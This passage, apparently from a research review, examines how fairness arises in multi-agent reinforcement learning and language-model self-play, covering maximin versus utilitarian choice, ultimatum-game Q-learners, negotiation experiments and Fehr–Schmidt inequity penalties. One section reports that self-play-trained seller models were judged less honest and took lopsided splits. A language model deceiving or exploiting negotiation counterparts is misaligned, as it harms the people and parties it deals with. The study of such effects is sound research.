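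Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York who is offered a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job if there were any chance, however small, of the plane crashing. Harsanyi argued that the rule works no better for a society. If there is only enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, maximin requires giving it to the one who is also dying of cancer and would gain a few months of life, rather than to the one who would recover fully. Avoiding probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a person who prepares only for the worst case acts as if it were almost certain.

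Rawls accepted that maximin is a poor rule for ordinary decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his defence, the parties are cautious for the same kind of reason that people insure a house, though with far more at stake, and not because they are timid by temperament. He also used the maximin argument mainly to defend basic liberties and equal opportunity, so a game about 10 units illustrates it only loosely at best.

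Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about the utility curve. Economists estimate utility from the gambles that people accept, and Rawls objected that a taste for gambling has no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that the gambles show how much different outcomes matter to a person. In training, the designer chooses the curve. A square root can represent either caution about being weak or concern for whoever is weak, but the formula is the same, so the policy learns the same gift.

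Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, showed that the two positions lie on one scale. If people become more and more averse to risk, maximising average utility comes closer and closer to maximin. The game with tripled gifts makes this visible. For each curve, the table gives the gift that maximises the average over the two roles, again assuming that units can be split:

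| Reward for receiving u units | Best gift | Strong role ends with | Weak role ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| √u | 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| log u | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| −1/u | 3.7 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| −1/u¹⁰ | 2.7 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| maximin | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Someone who wants equal payoffs would see the policies in the last four rows as increasingly fair, while someone who wants a high total would see them as increasingly wasteful, because the total falls from 20 units to 15. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed in a similar way. They began from different moral ideals, and their treatment of probability followed from those. The same seems true of training, since we can calculate which gift each curve produces but can't use that calculation to choose the curve.

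Researchers already train agents with adjustable curves. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses α-fairness, a family of objectives that shifts from maximizing total reward towards maximizing the lowest individual reward (maximin) as α increases. In versions of Cleanup and Harvest, it reports clearly lower inequality, measured by the Gini index, and high total reward.

Rawls's reasons for caution do not apply in ordinary self-play, because the designer knows that each role has probability ½ and a policy that does badly in one game plays millions more. A learner that maximises average reward is risk-averse only to the extent that the reward function makes it so. A designer who wants maximin has to build it in, for example by giving both copies the lower of their two rewards.

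Equality is not valuable for its own sake in either account. Rawls's parties feel no envy and would give up nothing to stop others from having more. Both Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's parties would choose payoffs of 12 and 6 over payoffs of 5 and 5.

### What the veil guarantees for teams

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, apply the veil of ignorance to machine learning. Engineers often have to program robots before knowing where each will work or what it will be able to do, so they write a contingency plan that specifies an action for every situation. If every robot is equally likely to end up in any situation, the game of choosing plans is symmetric, even when the robots and their surroundings later differ.

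Their main theorem concerns games with a common payoff, in which all players always receive the same reward. If the players share a plan, and no small change that they all make together would improve it, then the plan is a Nash equilibrium. This means that no player can gain by changing their own plan alone, whether the change is small or large.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one player could improve the result by switching to some action a. If both players in a two-player game switch to a with a small probability, say 1 per cent, the chance that exactly one switches is 1.98 per cent and the chance that both do is 0.01 per cent. A single switch improves the result by assumption, and the double switch matters less as the probability shrinks. A small enough change made by both players would therefore improve the plan, which contradicts the starting assumption that no such change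 could.

One of the paper's examples has two robots that want a resource only one can use. It is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each level is equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. If both act cautiously, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are, the resource is destroyed. The robots belong to one team and want the highest total. Their best shared plan is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high. This earns the team 5.04 on average. (The paper prints 4.28, but that figure counts every peaceful draw as worth 4, even when a robot with high need wins it.)

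If each robot instead cares only about its own reward, being aggressive is never worse than being cautious, and is better whenever the other robot might be cautious. The only shared plan in equilibrium is to be aggressive every time, which destroys the resource and leaves both robots with nothing. The veil is the same in both versions, so the team's 5.04 comes from the shared payoff. Even with that payoff, one robot gets everything and the other gets nothing.

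Even within a team, the guarantee covers only one player changing at a time. In another example, two taxis serve two destinations, and the team earns 2 if they choose different ones and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared plan is for both to toss a coin, which averages 1.5. But if one taxi favours a destination even slightly, the other does better by always choosing the opposite one. If the copies go on learning separately, each may settle on a different destination, which earns the team more. Emmons and colleagues found that in 36 to 60 per cent of randomly generated games, depending on size, the best shared plan they could find was unstable in this way.

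The theorem does not extend to players with opposed interests, because its proof relies on any gain for one player being a gain for all. In the dictator game with square-root rewards, the best shared plan is to give 5, which earns each player an average of 2.24. A player who switches to giving nothing raises its own average to 2.70 and lowers the other's to 1.12. A player who learns only from its own reward would make this switch, although a team would reject it because it reduces the joint reward.

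Emmons and colleagues do allow payoffs to differ slightly. If every player's payoff stays within ε of a common payoff, nobody can gain more than 2ε by deviating. This is useful for a team whose members have almost the same goals. In the dictator game with plain units, ε is 5, so the theorem limits the average gain from deviating to 10 units, but nobody could gain more than 5 anyway. The theorem also extends to several competing teams, but it then rules out only deviations by individual members, so a buyer's purchasing agents could satisfy it while taking everything they can from suppliers.

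The researchers left the Prisoner's Dilemma out of their experiments because giving both players a common payoff would remove the dilemma. Crediting a policy with both copies' rewards during training also gives the players a common payoff. If the agent keeps learning after deployment from its own reward alone, it is playing the original game again, and it earns the most by giving nothing.

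## What experiments with rotating roles found

In a one-round dictator game, a policy that learns from its own reward gives nothing, even if it spends half its games in the weak role. Some of the experiments closest to this setting let the weak player refuse an offer, and others let the same two players meet repeatedly. Either change can give a selfish player a reason to share, so it is hard to tell whether exchanging roles has any effect by itself.

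### Two Q-learners and an ultimatum game

Zheng and colleagues had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game and swap roles after every round. The proposer can offer 3, 5 or 8 of 10 units. Without seeing the offer, the responder chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest amount it will accept. If the offer is below this minimum, both get nothing. Selfish players are predicted to offer 3 and accept 3.

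Each player keeps two tables of values, one for proposing and one for responding. A table has nine rows, one for each combination of offer and minimum in the previous round, and three columns, one for each possible choice. The player chooses from the row for what just happened, at random in one round out of a hundred, and then updates the entry it used. Suppose the entry for offering 5 stands at 40, the responder accepts, and the best value in the next row is also 40. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the new value is

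0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 40) = 40.1

If this keeps happening, the value rises to 50 and stops there, because 50 is the total value of 5 units in every future round at that discount.

With these settings, after 100 million rounds, about 85 per cent of offers and minimums were 5, and nearly all the rest were 3. Other settings gave different results:

| Learning rate η | Discount factor γ | Result |
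|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers of 5 to responders that demand 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers of 3 to responders that accept 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No stable pattern |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers choose almost at random |

Fair play therefore needed players that retained old experience (a low η) and gave weight to later rounds (a high γ).

### How play settles

In the first phase, which lasts about 60,000 rounds, the players drop choices that lead to failed deals or poor returns. Responders stop demanding 8, because that blocks most deals, and proposers then stop offering it. Offering 3 to a responder that demands 5 earns neither player anything, so that combination disappears too. Three combinations remain: an offer of 5 to a responder that demands 5, an offer of 3 to a responder that accepts 3, and an offer of 5 to a responder that would have accepted 3.

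The last of these is unstable. The proposer eventually tries offering 3, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 7 units from then on. The responder may then raise its minimum to 5. Some runs settle on 5 because the proposer gives in first, and others settle on 3 because the responder does.

A long horizon helps the responder, as a simple calculation shows. At γ = 0.9, accepting 3 units in every round is worth 30, while refusing once and then receiving 5 in every round is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Refusing is still better if the proposer holds out for four rounds, but not for five. At γ = 0.1, accepting 3 in every round is worth 3.3 and refusing once is worth only about 0.6, so a short-sighted responder has no reason to refuse.

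The same calculation helps explain the results Zheng and colleagues got when they varied the low offer. When it was 1 unit, nearly all play was fair. At 4.5 units, fair and low choices were about equally common. A responder offered 1 unit can refuse up to 15 times without losing overall, but one offered 4.5 gains nothing by refusing even once.

Once a run has settled, a single refusal rarely changes it. If a proposer's offers of 3 have regularly been accepted, offering 3 has a value of 70, compared with 50 for offering 5. One refusal lowers the value of offering 3 to 67.5, so the proposer keeps offering 3. According to Zheng and colleagues' stability analysis, a single refusal would change the proposer's choice only if the learning rate were above 0.8. Whether a pair ends up fair therefore depends largely on what happens early in training.

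### Rotating, random and fixed roles

Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once with roles assigned at random in each round and once with each player keeping one role throughout. The results were very similar in all three versions. Even players that always proposed, and so never received an offer, learned to offer 5. This suggests that exchanging roles did not cause the fair offers.

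In all three versions, the responder can refuse, the partner stays the same, and later rounds count for a lot. These features are a more likely cause of the fair offers than role rotation. Play moves from 3 to 5 when the responder raises its minimum, and lowering the discount factor γ removes the fair offers even when roles still rotate.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from role exchange. A low offer changes the recipient's table for responding but not its table for proposing, so what a player learns in one role cannot carry over to the other. Zheng and colleagues' stability equations take even the future value of an offer from the proposing table, as if the player would always propose. The roles are still linked in one way under rotation, because the proposer was the recipient in the previous round and could answer a low offer with another low offer. The version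 with fixed roles lacks that link and still produced fair offers.

The results show that a learning proposer can stay fair while holding its role permanently, but they show this only for a responder that can refuse offers. Zheng and colleagues did not remove the veto after training to see whether the offers would stay fair. The results also do not establish whether a network shared between the roles would behave differently.

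### Rewarding equality as well as payoff

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, used the same game with fixed roles and gave the players a second objective. Each player has one table for its own payoff and another for a fairness reward r, which it receives whenever both players end the round with equal amounts. It chooses the action with the highest value of

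(1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value

where ω is the weight on fairness. At ω = 0 the players care only about payoff, and about 85 per cent of play is fair, as before. As ω and r increase, proposers come to offer 5 almost every time.

Responders follow a less simple pattern. When r is 2 units, most demand 5 at an ω of 0.2, accept 3 at 0.5, and demand 5 again at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe those that accept 3 as forgiving because they tolerate an occasional low offer from an otherwise fair proposer.

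The fairness reward explains much of this pattern. When ω is 0.2, proposers still have an incentive to offer 3, so a minimum of 5 protects the responder. At 0.5, proposers offer 5 to get their own fairness reward, and a low offer is usually a random trial. Accepting 3 units then adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the responder's combined reward. Refusing adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, because players also get the fairness reward when both receive nothing. At ω = 0.8, accepting adds 0.6 and refusing adds 1.6. Leaving aside any effect on later rounds, refusing gives the higher reward once ω exceeds 0.6. At ω = 1, responders choose all three minimums about equally often, including 8, which blocks the deal but still counts as fair.

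In the middle case, the proposer usually faces a responder that would accept 3, but offers 5 anyway. Proposers rewarded only for payoff soon stopped offering 5. The fairness reward can therefore sustain an equal offer when the responder no longer uses its veto to enforce one.

In both studies, the proposer can see the responder's previous minimum even after a deal, which a negotiator usually can't. In another version, Zhang and colleagues showed the proposer only its own previous offer and rewarded it only for payoff. When the responder also gave fairness little or no weight, both players settled on 3. When the responder gave fairness more weight, equal offers returned, although the proposer remained selfish. The fair offers in the original experiment therefore depended on what the proposer could observe, as well as on the veto and the long horizon. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report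 in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that what Q-learners observe also strongly affects how their play develops in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Language models in Deal or No Deal

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) studied language models instead of tabular agents. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages and then submit separate proposals. If the proposals don't match, both score zero. Both players have the same moves, so neither has the power a proposer has, though one may have more favorable values.

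The researchers varied the players' objective with a single number, λ. If the players' item scores are X and Y, the first player's reward is X + λY. At λ = 1 the game is cooperative, at λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own score, and at λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each of up to ten rounds of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers kept every player's record that scored above the average and trained the model to imitate it. They then tested the cooperative and mixed versions with people recruited online. In the table, the cooperative score is the sum for both players:

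| Objective | Partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (λ = 0) | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from completing more deals. In mixed games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues excluded games that ended without a deal. The trained models followed the rules better and invented fewer items, but did not become noticeably better at bargaining. Models trained on the strictly competitive version learned to reach agreements with their copies, but they did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

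These scores are weak evidence of how fairly the models divided the items. An average of 5.8 in self-play could mean that both copies scored 5.8, or that one scored 9 and the other 2.6. Liao and colleagues also report how often a deal was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other division would have helped one player without hurting the other. In self-play with the mixed objective, such deals rose from 2 to 46 per cent of games. However, giving every item to one player is Pareto-optimal if that player values them all. The cooperative reward doesn't favour equality either, since it depends only on the sum of the two players' scores.

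The method of choosing training examples could work against equal deals. At first the average score was so low that almost any agreement put at least one player above it, and usually both. But with an average of 5.8, a deal worth 5 to each player adds no examples, while one worth 8 and 3 adds only the record of the player who got 8. Measuring the gap between the two players' scores in each game would show whether this affected the divisions.

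### Later self-play with mixed motives

Recent work on negotiating language models often lacks part of the setup that matters here, in which one model plays both roles and their interests partly conflict. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, began with examples from self-play but did their reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained models to represent a user's interests in bargaining games. In two of these games, they scaled the reward around a deal that is efficient and leaves neither side preferring the other's share. The reward changes fastest near that deal but keeps rising as the model takes more.

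In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every participant in a conversation, often with opposing goals. A judge model rated the trained model higher than the original on empathy and willingness to compromise. But the training reward was also a judge's score, and it included relationships and social rules, so the change may have come from the reward rather than from playing every role. The researchers did not measure how evenly the participants divided anything.

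Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players share 10 coins in each round. A coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and they have to talk to find out who values coins more. Each then claims a number of coins, and if the claims total more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. On average, the players get the higher coin value equally often, and neither can refuse the outcome.

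If both players claim all the coins, they get 5 each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 points. If the player who values coins more takes them all, the average is 50. Standard self-play, in which each copy learned from its own reward, ended at 27.5. The agents truthfully told each other their positions and then claimed every coin. The same training produced greedy behaviour in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another division game, with models from several families. Changing positions was not enough to produce cooperation, even though the players met repeatedly. The contrast with the Q-learners fits the view that the veto matters, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

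Training on the sum of both players' rewards raised the average to 49.9, but these cooperative agents got only 17.5 against greedy agents, who got 50.6. A third method, Advantage Alignment, makes an agent more likely to help its partner when recent rounds have gone well for the agent itself, and less likely when they have gone badly. Its agents averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, who got 30.0. In two of eight training runs, the agents still became greedy.

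Cooperation in this game is fair only because the players change positions. In any one round, it gives one player 100 points and the other nothing. If one player always held the better position, the same policy would leave the other with nothing in every round, while greedy play would give them 5 points. Piche and colleagues did not test fixed positions, but this follows from the payoffs.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained one model as both buyer and seller, with its role chosen at random. Each side has a limit price, and the gap between the two limits is the surplus they can share. They exchange messages and make simultaneous offers for a few rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Either side can therefore block a deal, but neither has any memory of earlier negotiations. The model's reward was its own share of the surplus.

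Self-play led to uneven splits. Compared with the untrained model, two trained copies settled on prices that favoured the seller in most conditions, by up to 0.225 of the surplus. They also closed fewer deals, which reduced their combined gains by up to 0.14 of the surplus when one side knew more than the other. When neither side knew the other's limit, a judge model rated the trained sellers less honest, by 0.24 to 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The veto did not prevent any of this, which fits the results for short-sighted Q-learners, because refusing an offer has little long-term value if the partner will not remember it.

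Training in both roles may still have limited how much the seller raised the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained models only to sell, and tested them with an untrained buyer that did not know the seller's limit. These sellers raised the price by 0.35 to 0.47 of the surplus, while a seller trained in both roles raised it by about 0.09. The smaller increase could come from experience as a buyer or from less practice at selling under those conditions, since the joint training covered eight combinations of role and information.

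## Adding a penalty for unequal outcomes

In the experiments with rotating roles, fair splits depended mostly on vetoes, long horizons or rewards that already favoured equality. A designer can also build fairness into the reward, as Zhang and colleagues did with their bonus for equal outcomes. The more common method is inequity aversion, an intrinsic penalty that grows with the gap between the players, with separate weights for being behind and being ahead.

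### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The usual formula dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used it to explain why people share in some economic experiments and behave selfishly in others. For two players, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. Because max(…, 0) turns a negative gap into zero, only one of the two penalties can apply at a time.

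The α term, disadvantageous inequity aversion, lowers a player's utility when they have less than the other player, and researchers often compare it to envy. The β term, advantageous inequity aversion, lowers a player's utility when they have more, and is usually compared to guilt. If the payoffs are 8 and 2, and both players have α = 1 and β = 0.25, the richer player's utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5 and the poorer player's is 2 − 1 × 6 = −4.

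Each of the n players compares its outcome with every other player's. The formula divides both sums by n − 1 so that the penalties do not grow with the size of the group. Gaps between other players do not affect a player's penalties.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. At β = ½, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a unit and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs one unit and narrows the gap by two. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a unit away to narrow the gap by one, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind would give up 1 unit to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25 units.

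The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt justify this by noting that participants enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random. This justification does not cover an agent that always holds the strong role, so a designer who still targets equal payoffs in that case needs another reason.

### Ten units, with and without a veto

In the dictator game, a strong player who gives x units, up to half of the 10, keeps 10 − x and is ahead by 10 − 2x. Its utility is

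10 − x − β(10 − 2x) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)x

Each extra unit given therefore changes the utility by 2β − 1, which is negative if β is below ½ and positive if β is above it:

| Gift x | Gap | Utility at β = 0.25 | Utility at β = 0.5 | Utility at β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best gift is 0 units when β is below the threshold and 5 when it is above. The other weight, α, has no effect, because a strong player who gives 5 or less is never behind. Giving more than 5 is worse than giving 5 for any α, since the strong player keeps fewer units and falls behind. An agent with α = 5 and β = 0 therefore keeps all 10 units, like a selfish agent.

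Human dictators do not always give either nothing or half. In two experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, roughly 20 per cent of people in one and 60 per cent in the other gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a penalty that rises faster as the gap widens. For example, if a dictator has 10 to divide and the penalty is the squared gap divided by 24, the utility is 5.8 for a gift of 0, 6.5 for a gift of 2 and 5 for a gift of 5, so the best gift is 2. A designer who wants partial sharing can use this kind of penalty.

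Now suppose the weak player has a veto. Accepting an offer of x below 5 gives it a utility of x − α(10 − 2x). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the utility is 0. The weak player therefore refuses any offer below

10α / (1 + 2α)

The next table shows how this affects a strong player who cares only about its own units and knows the weak player's α:

| Weak player's α | Refuses offers below | Strong player's best whole offer | Best gift without a veto |
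|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 5 | 0 |

At α = 0, the weak player is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0, so the table uses the smallest offer the player is sure to accept. The threshold approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it, and the weak player always accepts 5 or more.

In a single round, a selfish player's threat to refuse is not credible, but a large enough penalty weight α makes it credible because refusing then gives the player higher utility than accepting.

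Fairness produced by α therefore depends on the veto, unlike fairness produced by β. This difference is easy to miss in self-play. If one policy with a high α and a low β plays both roles, it refuses low offers as the weak player and learns to make even offers as the strong player. Its splits look the same as those of a policy with β above ½.

The veto also stops protecting weak players when several of them compete. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which one player makes an offer, any number of others may accept it, and one of those who accept is chosen at random to get the deal. If at least one of them will accept any offer, the others cannot block a deal by refusing. An offer of 0 that everyone accepts is then an equilibrium however large the weak players' α is, provided the strong player's β is below (n − 1)/n. In an experiment with this game, the average offer fell to 15 per cent of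 the total by the fifth round, and 71 per cent of the responders would have accepted an offer of 0. A large buyer that can choose among many suppliers is in a similar position to the strong player.

Sharing also requires more guilt, meaning a higher β, in larger groups. Giving one unit to another player narrows the gap with that player by two but the gaps with the rest by only one. In a group of n players, the player who is ahead therefore shares only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is ½ for two players and 0.8 for five.

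### Extending the penalty over time

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs. In a game with many steps, rewards arrive at different times, and comparing them one step at a time is misleading. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a step later, each counts as ahead for one step, although they have eaten the same amount by the end.

Hughes and colleagues solved this problem by giving every agent a trace, a running total of its rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

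e_i(t) = γλ e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here r_i(t) is the agent's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that controls how fast the trace fades. The agent then learns from

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. (The published formula repeats the index j in the last term by mistake.) If γλ is 0.94, the agent that ate first has a trace of 0.94 after the second step and the other has a trace of 1, so the gap is only 0.06.

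The trace also makes the weights much more powerful than they look. An agent that eats an apple while it is ahead pays a penalty of β at that step, γλβ at the next, and so on until the trace fades. Discounting these later penalties in the usual way gives a total of

β / (1 − γ²λ)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is 14.5β. A weight of 0.05 has the same effect as a weight of 0.73 in a single division, if the agent stays ahead while the trace fades. In a two-player game with these settings, handing over an apple becomes worthwhile at a β of about 0.034 instead of 0.5. Above about 0.069, an agent that is ahead does better by not eating an apple at all, even if nobody else gets it. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out this kind of waste for people by keeping β below 1.

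Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They do not give their values for γ and λ, so the effective size of these weights is unknown. Anyone who copies the weights without the same traces may get a negligible or overwhelming penalty.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup, where someone has to clean the water before apples can grow, and Harvest, where eating too many apples destroys the supply. Each agent learned separately with a policy-gradient method and saw a 15 × 15 area of the map and the traces of all the agents. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

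Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, advantageous inequity aversion led to cooperation. In groups where all five agents had it, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning produces apples for the others, so it is the quickest way for an agent penalized for earning more than others to reduce its penalty. Disadvantageous inequity aversion did not help, because fining an agent that refuses to clean does not make cleaning more rewarding.

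The results in Harvest were nearly the opposite. Advantageous inequity aversion helped a little, while disadvantageous inequity aversion helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to hold back. With α = 5, an agent whose trace is 10 below that of one rival loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 points per step from that comparison alone, so the 1 point it gives up to impose a fine is small by comparison. But each fine removes 51 points from the group's total, as much as 51 apples would add. The agents preserved the apples but lost a large part of the benefit to fines.

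The Harvest result is good evidence that envy can enforce restraint, but weaker evidence about fairness. The researchers measured total reward, apples eaten, and how late in the game the agents ate them. None of these shows how evenly the agents shared the apples.

They also tested why the penalty works. In both games, the long-term damage from selfish behaviour arrives too late for an agent to connect it easily with what it did, while the penalty arrives almost immediately. When they delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This suggests that inequity aversion helps partly by giving agents earlier feedback about which actions cause harm.

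A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows why guilt discourages defection more when many agents cooperate. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 4, and that a guilty defector loses w times its lead over the group's average. If three-quarters of a large group cooperate, the average is 2.5 and the lead is 1.5. With w = 2, the defector's utility is 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the cooperator's 2, so cooperating is better. If only a quarter cooperate, the average is 3.5 and the lead is only 0.5, so the defector's utility is 3 and defecting is better.

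In this model, cooperation wins only if w times the share of cooperators is greater than 1, so the weight w must be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt did not allow weights that large, but traces can enlarge the weight enough. The group must also contain enough cooperators early in training. Hughes and colleagues argue that this happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to overeat and envy then gives some of them a reason to fine the rest.

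The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup only if enough agents had it, and the researchers acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". An agent without the penalty can eat while the guilty ones clean. The researchers add that the designer also has to choose the mix of agents, particularly in games where outcomes are unequal.

### Giving and taking apples

Three smaller games come closer to the division of 10 units. Two agents occupy separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

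| Game | Starting apples | Who can press | Effect of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All on the left | Left agent | Moves all its uneaten apples to the right |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | Left agent | Adds apples on the right at no cost to the left |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | Right agent | Removes all the left agent's uneaten apples |

Agents that learned only from their own rewards had no reason to press the button in any of the games, and Hughes and colleagues found that they behaved accordingly. Agents with advantageous inequity aversion pressed it significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples. In Dictate apples, pressing could only reduce the number of apples they ate. The agent on the right had no veto, so the result supports the prediction that guilt can produce giving without a veto.

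Agents with disadvantageous inequity aversion pressed the button in Take apples, destroying the richer agent's apples and gaining nothing. This resembles refusing a low offer, except that the agent kept its own apples. Such a button gives a weak player more power than a veto would, because using it requires no sacrifice.

The button in Dictate apples moves all the remaining apples, so the agent can split them evenly only by eating half before pressing it. Counting button presses therefore shows that the agents gave something, but not how fairly they shared.

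### Combining fairness with concern for others

Inequity aversion contains no direct concern for how much others have. A player who is behind would even prefer the others to have less. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a wish for others to do well with a preference for equality. For two agents with non-negative rewards, their utility is

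U = [s R_self^ρ + (1 − s) R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets the preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted sum with no such preference, and as ρ falls the utility gets closer to the lower of the two rewards. R is the discounted sum of rewards from the current step onwards, so the comparison is between the agents' future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues' method uses traces of past rewards.

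Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They trained each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode on average. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the results were:

| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
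| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

When the agents learned from the average of both rewards, one cleaned and the other ate, because the average does not depend on who gets the apples. The combined method's lead was smaller with a reliable cleaning beam. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined method, compared with 3 with inequity aversion.

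Changing one setting at a time separated the effects of the two motives. More concern for the other agent led to more cleaning, while with a stronger preference for equality the agents cleaned about the same amount but divided the work and the apples more evenly. When s became very small, equality fell sharply.

In Harvest, the combined method earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.49 for agents that learned only from their own rewards. This comparison used a single random seed, and all the methods produced fairly equal rewards, so it provides little evidence about fairness. The inequity-averse agents may also have been a weak baseline. Wei and colleagues describe them as comparing rewards from the previous time step, which suggests that they lacked the long traces of the original method.

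The successful settings would produce strange behavior in the 10-unit game. With ρ = 0.2, an agent that gives its own reward a weight of only 0.3 would give away about 7.4 units as a dictator. In the weak role, it would accept an offer of nothing, because it values the other player's 10 units and refusing would destroy them. Two such agents can treat each other well, but a selfish partner could take everything. In the experiments, the agents also tended not to punish free riders.

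### Comparing outcomes without seeing rewards

In all these methods, each agent sees the others' rewards. Outside a simulation, a company's bargaining agent would rarely know how much a deal was worth to the other side. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replaced the others' rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its current observation, its action and its next observation. During training, it also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and uses the same model to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates go into the traces and the inequity penalty. After training, each agent's policy needs only that agent's own observations.

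The researchers also added a look-ahead, which credits each agent with the reward it is likely to earn from its current position. A trace alone makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look worse off, even if it is about to eat the apples its work produced. The look-ahead reduces this false gap.

They trained five agents in Cleanup, tuned each method on three random seeds, and then repeated the training on eight new ones. The table shows average results per episode. The last method has no penalty for inequality and simply rewards an agent when the others do well:

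| Training reward | Apples for the whole group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 251 |
| Concern for others, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

Agents with estimates and the look-ahead each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The agents with concern for others produced more apples and would rank first if only the group's total were reported, but their outcomes were the least equal. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and one ended with nothing.

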